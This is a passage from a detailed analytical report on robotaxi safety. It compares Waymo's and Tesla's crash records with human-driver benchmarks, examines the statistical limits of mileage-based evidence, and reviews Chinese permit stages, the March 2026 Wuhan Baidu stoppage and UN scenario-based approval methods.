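The comparison in the last column is deliberately biased against Waymo, because it counts every injury that anyone alleged after a crash with a Waymo car but only those of human drivers' injury crashes that were reported to the police. Waymo's rate is still about half the human rate or less in every city.

Part of the difference between the benchmarks comes from a correction for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The correction accounts for nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. It is based on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by city. Without the correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The results for airbag deployments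 and serious injuries do not use the correction, so it cannot explain the improvement in those results.

In San Francisco the correction explains much less. Waymo's benchmark there is more than five times as high as IIHS's, apparently mainly because the two cover different places. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is more relevant to a taxi service that operates in dense neighbourhoods. But it strongly affects the headline figure, because San Francisco accounts for 54% of the injury crashes in the human estimate and only 30% of the miles. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be about 73%.

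Matching by location does not remove every advantage of easier driving. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Waymo can also keep its cars off the road in dense fog, while the human figures include people who drove in it. None of the cities gets much snow. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If Waymo does more of its driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, a benchmark that does not account for time of day makes its cars look worse than they are.

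Another objection is that beating "average human drivers" is a low standard because they include drunk, tired and distracted people. IIHS's president, David Harkey, made a related point in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) when he compared the cars with people "who can be impaired or drowsy". The average is the right comparison for estimating what happens when a Waymo replaces an ordinary car, but it does not show how safe a car could reasonably be. Still, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate below a fifth of Waymo's benchmark to do better than its cars.

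Some studies also compare driverless cars with narrower groups of human drivers. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Better crash-avoidance equipment in new cars therefore made little difference to the comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and found that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile, but the data covered only about a million Waymo miles.

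Robotaxis also drive with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. The injury figures are therefore an imperfect measure of driving skill. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is the same size as its reduction in injury crashes. This is convincing, at least for the more violent collisions.

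### Software that changes while the miles accumulate

RAND's statistical argument requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini on this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. Waymo has changed its software many times and expanded into new cities, so most of its 271.3 million miles are evidence about versions that are no longer on the road.

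Waymo replies that researchers evaluate older safety technology the same way, often combining several manufacturers' versions of automatic braking, and that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part. Recent miles also make up a large share of the record. An earlier version of Waymo's hub covered 170.7 million miles to the end of 2025, so the fleet drove 37% of its total in the following six months.

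The estimate has also stayed stable. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had at 7.1 million miles. The company reported 82% fewer in an update covering more than 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026), and 82% again in September. If its injury crash rate had doubled in the most recent quarter, the last figure would have fallen to about 79%. Steady results over so many software versions are good evidence that Waymo's approval process usually works.

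Miles already driven cannot show that the next software release is safe. Waymo's fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month and has about 11 injury crashes in that distance. A release that was a third more dangerous would have about 15, but an unchanged fleet would have at least that many by chance in roughly one month in six. The record is a reason to trust Waymo's methods, but each new release still needs its own evidence from simulation and testing.

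The analysis also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has not driven enough miles on them for a comparison. Waymo's crash record therefore has no direct bearing on the problems that led California to ban the company's cars from freeways.

### Why claims about deaths remain weak

At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet that also averaged three would have no deaths 5% of the time and at most one death 20% of the time, so even a very good record over this distance could be luck.

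A single death also greatly changes what the mileage can prove. With no deaths, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, which only just matches the human rate. One death would raise the limit to 1.75, two to 2.3 and three to 2.9. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its count of serious-injury crashes but does not report them separately, and says it has not driven far enough to compare them with a human benchmark. That count is three, so Waymo has confirmed at most three fatal crashes.

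The human benchmark is also less certain for deaths. The national figure counts people killed and includes freeways and country roads. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on city roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, not three. The difference would be statistically significant if Waymo's cars had been in no more than one fatal crash, but not if they had been in two or three.

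The 95% reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, because many of the same mistakes cause both. Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a rare failure could cause deaths without adding many serious injuries, and simulations of past crashes provide little evidence about new kinds of crashes.

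Better evidence may arrive around the end of 2027, when Waymo would reach about 570 million miles at its recent pace of 50 million a quarter. If its true death rate is 80% below the national one, it would have an 87% chance of recording two deaths or fewer over that distance, which would be enough to show at 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the human one. Proving a small improvement would still take billions of miles.

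### The missing mileage of other companies

These results apply only to Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not how far their cars have driven, and Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for this comparison. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox cars, including some with safety drivers, but could not tell whether that number was high or low.

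Cruise's driverless cars had 41 such crashes, compared with 64 for Waymo's, but Cruise had driven only a little over five million miles by October 2023. If all of those miles were driverless, it had about eight crashes per million miles, twice the human rate in the four cities and more than three times the rate in San Francisco. This rough estimate suggests that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, even though they had fewer crashes in total.

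*Where ADS Crashes Differ* works around the lack of mileage by comparing each company's mix of crashes. This can show, for example, that turning collisions make up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but not how often its cars crash. Rear-end collisions account for 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of those involving human drivers, yet Waymo's cars have about half as many of them per mile as human drivers do.

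The crash reports are also hard to use, because NHTSA designed them to find defects and support recalls. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating such reports as measures of safety and ranks studies that adjust for mileage above them. The reports do not make clear whether the software or a person was driving just before impact, or whether a remote worker was steering or only giving advice. Companies can also redact the entire description of a crash.

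In June 2025 NHTSA set a minimum level of property damage for some reports, which should remove many trivial incidents. The same revision deleted the postcode of each crash, which researchers need to match crashes to roads. The agency restored it that September.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to keep one complete record for each crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They read every report themselves, which they think will be unsustainable as fleets grow. Even with California's new mileage reports, a company operating only in other states can report its crashes without revealing how far its cars drove.

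## Tesla's robotaxis: from customers' supervised driving to cars without monitors

Unlike Waymo, Tesla developed its driving software largely on cars it had already sold, with their owners supervising. In June 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began removing these monitors. Tesla announces its mileage only occasionally, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate for only part of the time since then.

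### From customers' cars to a taxi service

Tesla sells drivers a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system, and a footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Customers had driven more than six billion miles with it by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later, FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions. These customers do much the same job as Waymo's safety drivers, but without the screening and training that California requires of test crews.

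The Austin service started with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). They were ordinary Model Y SUVs. The monitor in the passenger seat could watch the road but not reach the pedals. Within days, federal regulators were looking into apparent traffic violations, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

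Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in July 2025 that the service would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year. It grew far more slowly. In early June 2026, only about 20 cars were running without a monitor, and Tesla had 42 robotaxis on the Texas register (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*).

### How far the monitors have gone

The mileages in the table are Tesla's own, and count only driving without a monitor unless the table says otherwise.

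| Date in 2026 | Change in the service | Miles without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | First rides without a monitor, in Austin | |
| April | Dallas and Houston follow | |
| July | Miami, Orlando and Tampa follow | 380,000 by 22 July |
| August | The last monitors appear to have left the Austin cars | |
| September | The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, enters service in Austin | 1 million by 3 September; nearly 2 million by the end of the month |
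| October | | 3.1 million by 18 October |
| November | The Cybercab enters service in Dallas | |
| December | Austin's service area grows to 689 square miles | 10 million "autonomous" miles by 2 December, possibly including some with a monitor |

Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) covers the Texas expansion in April. The August entry is less certain. Bonk (2026) reported it cautiously in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* because the evidence was two weeks of sightings collected by Robotaxi Tracker, a volunteer website.

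By mid-November the service also covered Fort Worth and San Antonio, Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Only the cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had human drivers supervising them.

The number of cars is also uncertain. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register on 17 November, but a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Nine days later the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, of which riders had spotted 518 (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). By early December the whole fleet was driving about 230,000 miles a day (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%*, 2026), which could mean 1,500 cars averaging about 150 miles each or 1,000 cars averaging 230.

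Tesla still has people who can intervene remotely, and some of them drive the cars instead of only advising them. In July 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* described a crash report that Tesla had classified as a remote-operator collision (Walford, 2026). Motorhead (2026), an analyst critical of Tesla, found five crashes in which a remote driver was in control, three of them since 22 January, but none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). In four of the five Tesla crashes, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the remote driver took over.

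These five crashes show that some of Tesla's driverless cars depend on a person and a radio link to get out of trouble. They do not show that remote driving is usually dangerous, because rescues that ended without a crash, however many there were, would not appear in the federal data.

The Cybercab also complicates the supervised stage because it is designed without a steering wheel, so a human supervisor can't take over the driving. Tesla tests versions with a steering wheel and pedals on public roads. Four of the eight Cybercab crashes in the federal data by November involved supervised cars, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). According to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), NHTSA has also sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal vehicle standards, with answers due by 30 October.

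### The crash reports

Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin to NHTSA in the first eight months. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on roughly 800,000 paid miles. Tesla's own figure for ordinary drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) put the robotaxis' crash rate at about four times that of human drivers.

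Both numbers in that comparison are weak. Fortune (2026) explained that the mileage was partly projected from about 700,000 paid miles at the end of November. Paid miles also leave out the distance a taxi drives between fares. The robotaxi crash count includes minor scrapes. Before the insurers' researchers filtered out such scrapes, Waymo's driverless cars had one reported crash every 134,000 miles, so they too would look worse than human drivers by this test.

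A crash rate for all the driving with monitors cannot be calculated. In July 2026 Tesla reported a total of 2.5 million paid miles, 380,000 of them without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. The remaining 2.1 million appear to include miles driven in the Bay Area, while the 17 crashes known by April all happened in Austin.

Motorhead counts 24 crashes over nearly 2 million miles for the cars without monitors up to the end of September. That is 12 per million miles, or one every 83,000 miles, with a 95% Poisson interval from one every 56,000 to one every 130,000. A remote driver may have been in control in up to three of the crashes. The rate is higher than Waymo's 7.4 per million in the unfiltered insurers' data. The two companies drove in different cities and periods, so the comparison is rough, but NHTSA's looser reporting rules since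 June 2025 should have lowered Tesla's count.

Motorhead describes the crashes as surging, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew even faster. If it rose at a steady percentage rate between Tesla's announcements, the cars had driven about 460,000 miles by the end of July, or one crash every 51,000 miles. In August and September they averaged one about every 100,000 miles. A difference this large in Tesla's favour would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it is weak evidence of improvement and certainly not of decline. Electrek (2026) had made the general point that crash counts depend on how much the cars drive in March, when Tesla reported only one new crash after a month in which an ice storm had shut the service for several days.

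Many of the crashes were minor. The Cybercab reports include a pothole at 5 mph and a car that another vehicle hit from behind. Until at least February 2026, Tesla withheld the description of every crash as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell its serious crashes from its trivial ones. EVXL noted that Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro all published their crash descriptions. Tesla's have since become public, and Motorhead used them to identify the remote drivers. In two of those five cases, the form itself had no mention of a remote operator.

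### Tesla's own safety report

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in July 2026 that the unsupervised cars had had "zero notable incidents". Motorhead counted about nine reportable crashes involving these cars by the end of that month, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

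Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. According to a machine-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the company claimed no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over that distance.

The injury claim is hard to reconcile with the federal reports. In September a Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later reported having sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the report, which classifies the injury as minor with hospitalization. Loynds mentions a similar classification for a Cybercab crash at 5 mph in Austin. Tesla may not regard these as injury crashes, and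 most people would not call driving over a pothole a collision.

Whether two such cases suggest that the fleet is safer than human drivers depends on the benchmark. If human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance, a fleet no safer than them would have two or fewer less than 1% of the time. But at the insurers' rate for human drivers in Austin, 1.42 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had only about 4.4. A fleet that matched that rate would have two or fewer about 18% of the time.

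The airbag result is stronger evidence for Tesla, because it is hard to dispute whether an airbag deployed. Waymo's human benchmark implies about five deployments over 3.1 million miles, close to Tesla's estimate of four. A fleet that averaged four deployments over that distance would have none only about 2% of the time. If the summary is accurate, Tesla's driverless cars probably have fewer violent crashes than human drivers, although 3.1 million miles are too few to estimate how many fewer.

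Tesla's more recent mileage could provide much more evidence. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla had not explained whether the 10 million included supervised driving, but most of those miles were probably unsupervised. The fleet's daily mileage nearly tripled to 230,000 in the six weeks before the announcement. At an average of about 150,000 miles a day, the fleet would have added nearly 7 million miles to the 3.1 million in the safety report. About four-fifths of Tesla's driverless miles would then date from after September, when Motorhead's crash count ends.

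### Why California recorded no test miles

Tesla reported no autonomous test miles on California's public roads for 2025, the sixth year in a row, and only 562 miles in total since 2016, according to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026). Its Bay Area service alone passed a million miles within about three months of its launch in July 2025, Electrek reported, but none of those miles counted because California's figures exclude systems below Level 3 and Tesla classifies FSD as Level 2.

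Legally, the Bay Area service is a chauffeur business whose drivers use driver assistance. Tesla runs it under a CPUC charter permit. Its only DMV permit is for testing with a safety driver. In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had not applied for the permits for driverless testing or deployment. Tesla also lacks the CPUC's approval to carry passengers without a driver. In November the Bay Area cars still had drivers.

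Musk has blamed the state's slow approval process. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, disagrees. He told Goytia that "regulators are ready, and they are not". At the pace of those first three months, the Bay Area cars would cover the 50,000 supervised miles required for a driverless testing permit in about five days. But Tesla would have to drive those miles as declared tests of an autonomous system and file the state's monthly reports. In comments on the draft rules, the company questioned the need for minimum mileages and compulsory road testing and called the reporting requirements "overly burdensome".

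Tesla's classification is consistent with its telling customers that they must supervise the software. It is harder to defend as a description of the technology, since a modified version of the same software drives empty cars in Texas. Because of the classification, California has almost no data on Tesla's automated driving, even though it collects more data on automated driving than other states.

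### What six billion supervised miles can show

Tesla's first argument is that its customers have supervised six billion miles of driving, about 22 times Waymo's driverless total, on far more kinds of road than any test fleet covers. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would have come up about 60 times. Engineers can use recordings of such events to find faults, train the software and build simulations.

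A large fleet also allows *shadow testing*. New software runs in the background of a customer's car without controlling it, and the computer records what the software would have done. When the software's choice differs from the driver's, engineers can examine the case. This is an inexpensive way to find unusual situations, but it cannot measure a crash rate well. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, and only simulating the software's choice could suggest whether it would have led to a crash.

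Tesla also argues that it has removed monitors carefully. According to AllMind's transcript, Musk said in July 2026 that expansion was limited by the need to avoid harming anyone, because a single injury would make headlines worldwide and bring in regulators. The small fleet of early 2026 is consistent with that account, but also with the software not being ready.

Critics reply that supervised miles measure the car and its driver together. If the pair crashes once every 5 million miles and drivers fail to correct one dangerous mistake in 100, the software alone would crash every 50,000 miles. If they fail to correct one in ten, it would crash every 500,000. Another billion supervised miles would make the 5 million figure more precise but would not narrow this tenfold range, which depends on how attentive the drivers were. Research on supervision gives some idea of how attentive drivers are,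 but not for Tesla's customers on their own roads.

Drivers also choose where to use FSD. They may switch it off before a junction they don't trust, which would remove the hardest driving from the record. The record also depends on the mix of roads, and city streets made up 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 safety report, up from 36% in November 2025, according to Motorhead. Among Teslas using driver assistance, crashes in which an airbag deployed rose by 186% off the highway and by 160% on it in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Subscriptions rose by 67% in the year to September, but each subscriber may be using the system more, so the faster rise in crashes does not establish that the system has become less safe.

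Some owners log their drives and takeovers on volunteer websites, providing an alternative to Tesla's own figures. These logs share a weakness with California's disengagement reports, since each driver decides which takeovers were necessary, and unlike those reports they have no common legal definition of a disengagement. Owners also choose whether to contribute. An enthusiast may let the car continue through an awkward manoeuvre that a nervous owner would stop, while someone who has just had a fright may be keener to record it. The first bias lowers the number of recorded takeovers and the second raises it, so no simple adjustment to the total can correct for both. The logs are most useful when the same people drive the same routes before and after a software update and the change is large.

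### The data that would decide it

Tesla could test how well supervised driving predicts safety without monitors, because it has run the same service in Austin both ways. It could simulate what would have happened without each intervention there, predict how often the cars would crash once the monitors left, and compare that prediction with the actual crash rate. If the two agreed, supervised driving would be much better evidence of how safe the cars would be without monitors in the next city. If the actual rate was several times higher, Tesla would know that its simulator or its monitors' records were missing something.

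Outsiders would need the monthly mileage figures that the insurers' researchers want from every company, listed separately for the Model Y and the Cybercab, and an unredacted description of every crash. They would also need to know how often remote staff drive the cars, including when nothing goes wrong. Two cars with the same crash rate are still different products if one needs a remote driver every 100 miles and the other every 10,000.

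Tesla has probably driven enough miles already to show whether its injury-crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the insurers' rate for Austin, human drivers would have about 14 injury crashes in 10 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have seven or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a record that good would be convincing evidence of a lower rate. The remaining obstacle is publishing the data, which is up to Tesla unless regulators require it.

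The answer will matter more if Tesla offers unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027, as it has promised (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Robotaxis operate in areas that Tesla has chosen, with staff who can take over remotely. Private owners will want to drive almost anywhere, and even a good robotaxi record would not show how the software performs on roads that Tesla has so far kept its driverless cars off.

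## Test zones in China and the United Nations approval rules

Tesla can keep its mileage private partly because American regulators mostly let companies vouch for their own cars. Officials elsewhere have a larger role. In Chinese cities, they decide when the safety driver may leave the driver's seat and how many cars may run without one. Under rules that the United Nations vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, a government authority will review a maker's safety case before approving the car for sale. Official control does not prevent every failure. On one evening in March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, where their operator had years of experience.

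### Beijing's stages

Beijing was among the first Chinese cities to write rules for road tests. According to the legal news service Conventus Law (2018), a company first had to test its cars in closed fields that the authorities recognised, covering prescribed scenes and a prescribed distance. On public roads, the test driver had to be able to take over at any moment. China Daily's *Beijing releases licenses for self-driving car road testing* (2018) gave the distance as 5,000 km (about 3,100 miles) and said the cars also had to pass assessments. The city opened 33 roads for testing, 105 km in all, on the outskirts and away from dense housing.

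A later version of the rules let a group of cars share the distance, according to Yicai Global's *Beijing Is China's Third City to Set Rules for Self-Driving Vehicle Tests*. Each car had to cover at least 100 km on closed ground, and at least one had to cover 1,000 km. The rules also required each safety driver to complete 100 hours of test driving and each car to have insurance of 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

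Beijing specified 3,100 miles of testing on the track, whereas California specifies 50,000 miles on the road and no track distance. Beijing's shorter distance is even weaker statistical evidence than California's. The assessments probably matter more than the distance, because examiners choose the situations the car has to handle.

In September 2020 Beijing began building a "high-level" demonstration zone around E-Town, a district of factories and offices in the city's south-east. Since October 2021 the zone has allowed what it calls unmanned tests, in stages that depend on where the supervisor is. The table combines reports from Xinhua, the state news agency; China Daily's *Beijing's first batch of self-driving passenger cars performs road tests* (2023); and two Beijing Municipal Government notices, *Fully Autonomous Driving Demonstration Applications Launched in Beijing E-Town* (2023) and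 *Beijing Launches Unmanned Autonomous Driving Tests on Expressways and Highways*.

| Date | Supervisor | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | In the driver's seat | 33 roads, 105 km in total |
| April 2022 | In the front passenger seat, in a paid pilot service | 14 cars |
| January 2023 | Outside the car, in remote tests | 20 cars, 20 square km, set hours |
| April 2023 | Outside the car, in a service the public can hail | 20 cars, 60 square km |
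| January 2025 | Not in the driver's seat, in tests on expressways | Nearly 90 km of routes, set hours |

In these permits, "unmanned" means only that the driver's seat is empty. The 2022 cars still carried a supervisor, much like Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin, so they were not driverless in the usual sense.

Moving the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat is a cautious step, because the person can still watch the road and help passengers. But someone in the passenger seat usually can't steer around a hazard. The car therefore loses much of its human protection at this stage, even though people outside can still see someone in it.

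The city controlled risk at each step mainly by limiting the number of cars, the area and the hours. These limits reduce the harm a bad system can do, but also how much officials can learn. The public service was announced a little over three months after the remote tests were. If all 20 cars had driven 100 miles every day in between, they would have covered about 200,000 miles. At the rates the American insurers' researchers found in four cities, human drivers would average about 0.3 injury crashes over that distance, so a record without injury crashes at this stage could not show that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

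By August 2025, the zone had attracted 35 companies, whose cars had driven more than 38 million km (24 million miles), China Daily reported. Beijing drew on its experience to write a city law, the Beijing Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, which took effect on 1 April 2025 and covers Level 3 and above, according to China Justice Observer. Cars must pass road testing and a safety assessment before a company can apply for the next stage of trials, according to CarSifu's *Beijing unveils plans to boost driverless vehicle use in capital* (2024). The law penalises companies that test without approval or fail to appoint qualified safety operators and remote monitors (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International).

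The law also introduces an annual inspection. Hu Fangfang, who runs vehicle testing at a Beijing inspection institute and helped draft the law, told China Daily that traditional inspections do not cover intelligent systems. An annual check should catch worn sensors and poor maintenance, but it will be less effective for software, which may change many times between inspections.

In February 2026, Hong Kong's transport department let staff in a control centre monitor Baidu's test cars while backup operators were still on board. It issued a driverless permit for the airport island only after these trials met its requirements, and testing was due to start on 27 July, according to Global Times' *World's first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system* (2026). This overlap between stages meant that Baidu could find faults in the remote link while someone in the car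 could still deal with them.

### Apollo Go and the Wuhan stoppage

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, has taken its robotaxi service Apollo Go through all of these stages. It received one of Beijing's first road-test licences in 2018, one of the first passenger-seat permits in 2022 and, with the start-up Pony.ai, the first permits for remote supervision in 2023. Wuhan, a city in central China, became the site of its largest driverless operation. Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) reports that driverless cabs there were handling ordinary traffic by the summer of 2024, and that one braked hard when a motorcycle swerved in front of it.

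FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Apollo Go's Wuhan operating area covers 3,000 square km and that, at the service's peak there, the average car completed 20 orders a day. Baidu's results for the second quarter of 2026 put Apollo Go in 28 cities worldwide, with more than 350 million km of autonomous driving. More than 240 million km of that (about 149 million miles) was driverless, a little over half of Waymo's total. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from that distance without a comparable count of crashes.

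On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of the Wuhan cars stopped without pulling over. Some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stationary robotaxis from behind, as Wang Zhen reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Some passengers waited for hours.

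The help available to them varied. One passenger saw an on-screen promise of staff within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. Another said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he had to ring customer service more than 20 times, according to ifeng Tech's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A support centre that copes with one stuck car can fail when 100 stop together. If ten operators each need ten minutes per car, the last passengers wait an hour and a half to speak to anyone.

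The police said the likely cause was a "system failure". An agent told one passenger that it was a network fault, and Chinese news sites have described a failure in the cloud, the remote computers that support the fleet. By early September, Baidu had not published the cause or the changes it had made.

An industry source quoted by the Chinese news site The Paper thought the cars had probably detected a problem and stopped deliberately. The source compared this with December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals and Waymo cars stopped in the road. If the source is right, each car in Wuhan may have done roughly what its designers intended. But engineers usually choose a minimal risk condition for one car with one fault. Stopping in a lane may be acceptable when one taxi does it, but much less so when a hundred do it across a city's main roads.

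None of the earlier stages was likely to reveal this problem. Twenty cars can't overwhelm a support centre, and a safety driver can drive a stalled car away. Average breakdown rates wouldn't have helped predict it either. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis and each gets stuck for an hour once a month. On average, fewer than one would be stuck at any moment, and unrelated breakdowns would practically never stop 100 at once. A stoppage that large needs a shared cause, and Waymo's clustered intrusions into construction zones probably had one too. If the cause in Wuhan was a lost connection, Baidu could have tested for the problem by cutting the link to a group of cars on a closed track and watching where they stopped.

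In mid-April three ministries responded by telling local governments to inspect their own road-test programmes, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). The authorities then stopped issuing new permits nationwide, which also kept companies from adding cars to their fleets. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that this was at least the second such pause after an incident involving Baidu. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

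Baidu's Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. In early August it in effect went back a stage, returning only to three outlying districts with simpler traffic. In one of them, Caidian, users could place orders but found no cars to accept them.

### How the UN method divides the work

China's permits control where a car may run, while the UN rules mainly specify the evidence a manufacturer must assemble before an authority approves a type of vehicle. The UN rules grew out of the New Assessment/Test Method, which UN working groups developed because no single test can cover every situation an automated car may meet.

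*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes five "pillars" of safety assessment: simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit, and monitoring in service. All five draw on a catalogue of scenarios. ASAM, a standards association in the car industry, lists the catalogue as a sixth part in *Testing and type approval*.

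| Part | What it can catch that the others may miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | A type of situation that the maker forgot to test | Omits what nobody has recorded or imagined |
| Simulation | Failures that occur only at particular speeds, gaps or timings | Depends on accurate models of sensors and people |
| Track tests | Errors in the simulator, and faults in real brakes and sensors | Covers few cases, all of them staged |
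| Road tests | Surprises in unscripted traffic | Dangerous events are rare, and the safety driver cuts them short |
| Audit | Weak management, poor procedures and unreliable test tools | Sound procedures can still produce a car with a dangerous fault |
| Monitoring in service | Problems that need a large fleet, or that arrive with an update | Finds them after the public has faced the risk |

Earlier cases show why the division makes sense. An auditor could have discovered that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department or safety plan without putting a car on the road. Tests drawn from a catalogue that included pedestrians away from crosswalks would have exposed the gap in its software. By contrast, Waymo's trouble with freeway construction emerged in service, after years of testing and a well-documented approval process.

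ASAM notes that engineers have to compare a simulator's results with those from the track and the road to find out whether it is trustworthy. Finding unknown hazards takes road tests and monitoring, and each newly found hazard should then go into the catalogue so that the next maker has to test for it.

A catalogue combines scenarios that experts devise with ones that researchers extract from crash records and everyday driving. Each database usually covers one country or region, so European research projects are building a shared layer that lets a manufacturer search several databases and measure how well the results cover its car's operational design domain. Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend testing common scenarios as well as hard ones, since cars mostly drive in ordinary traffic.

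With good records, engineers can turn the results into an estimate of risk:

Risk = Σ (exposureₛ × P(crash | s) × severityₛ)

The car's risk can be estimated by multiplying, for each scenario, how often the car meets it, the chance of a crash when it does, and the harm such a crash causes, then adding up the results for the whole operational design domain. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 10,000 miles, the simulated car hits one in 1,000 of these pedestrians, and one collision in five causes a serious injury. The scenario then contributes one serious injury every 50 million miles.

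Like Mcity's crash estimates, the result is only as accurate as the traffic data behind it. A scenario missing from the catalogue adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is, so omissions always make the car look safer.

Some requirements are not suited to calculation. Op den Camp and de Gelder take examples from an earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping. A minimum following distance is specific enough for testers to mark as pass or fail. The duty to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" needs an argument about which collisions those are. For a less precise requirement, such as steady driving that doesn't confuse others, the maker shows how the car behaves, and the authority checks the test reports or repeats a few tests.

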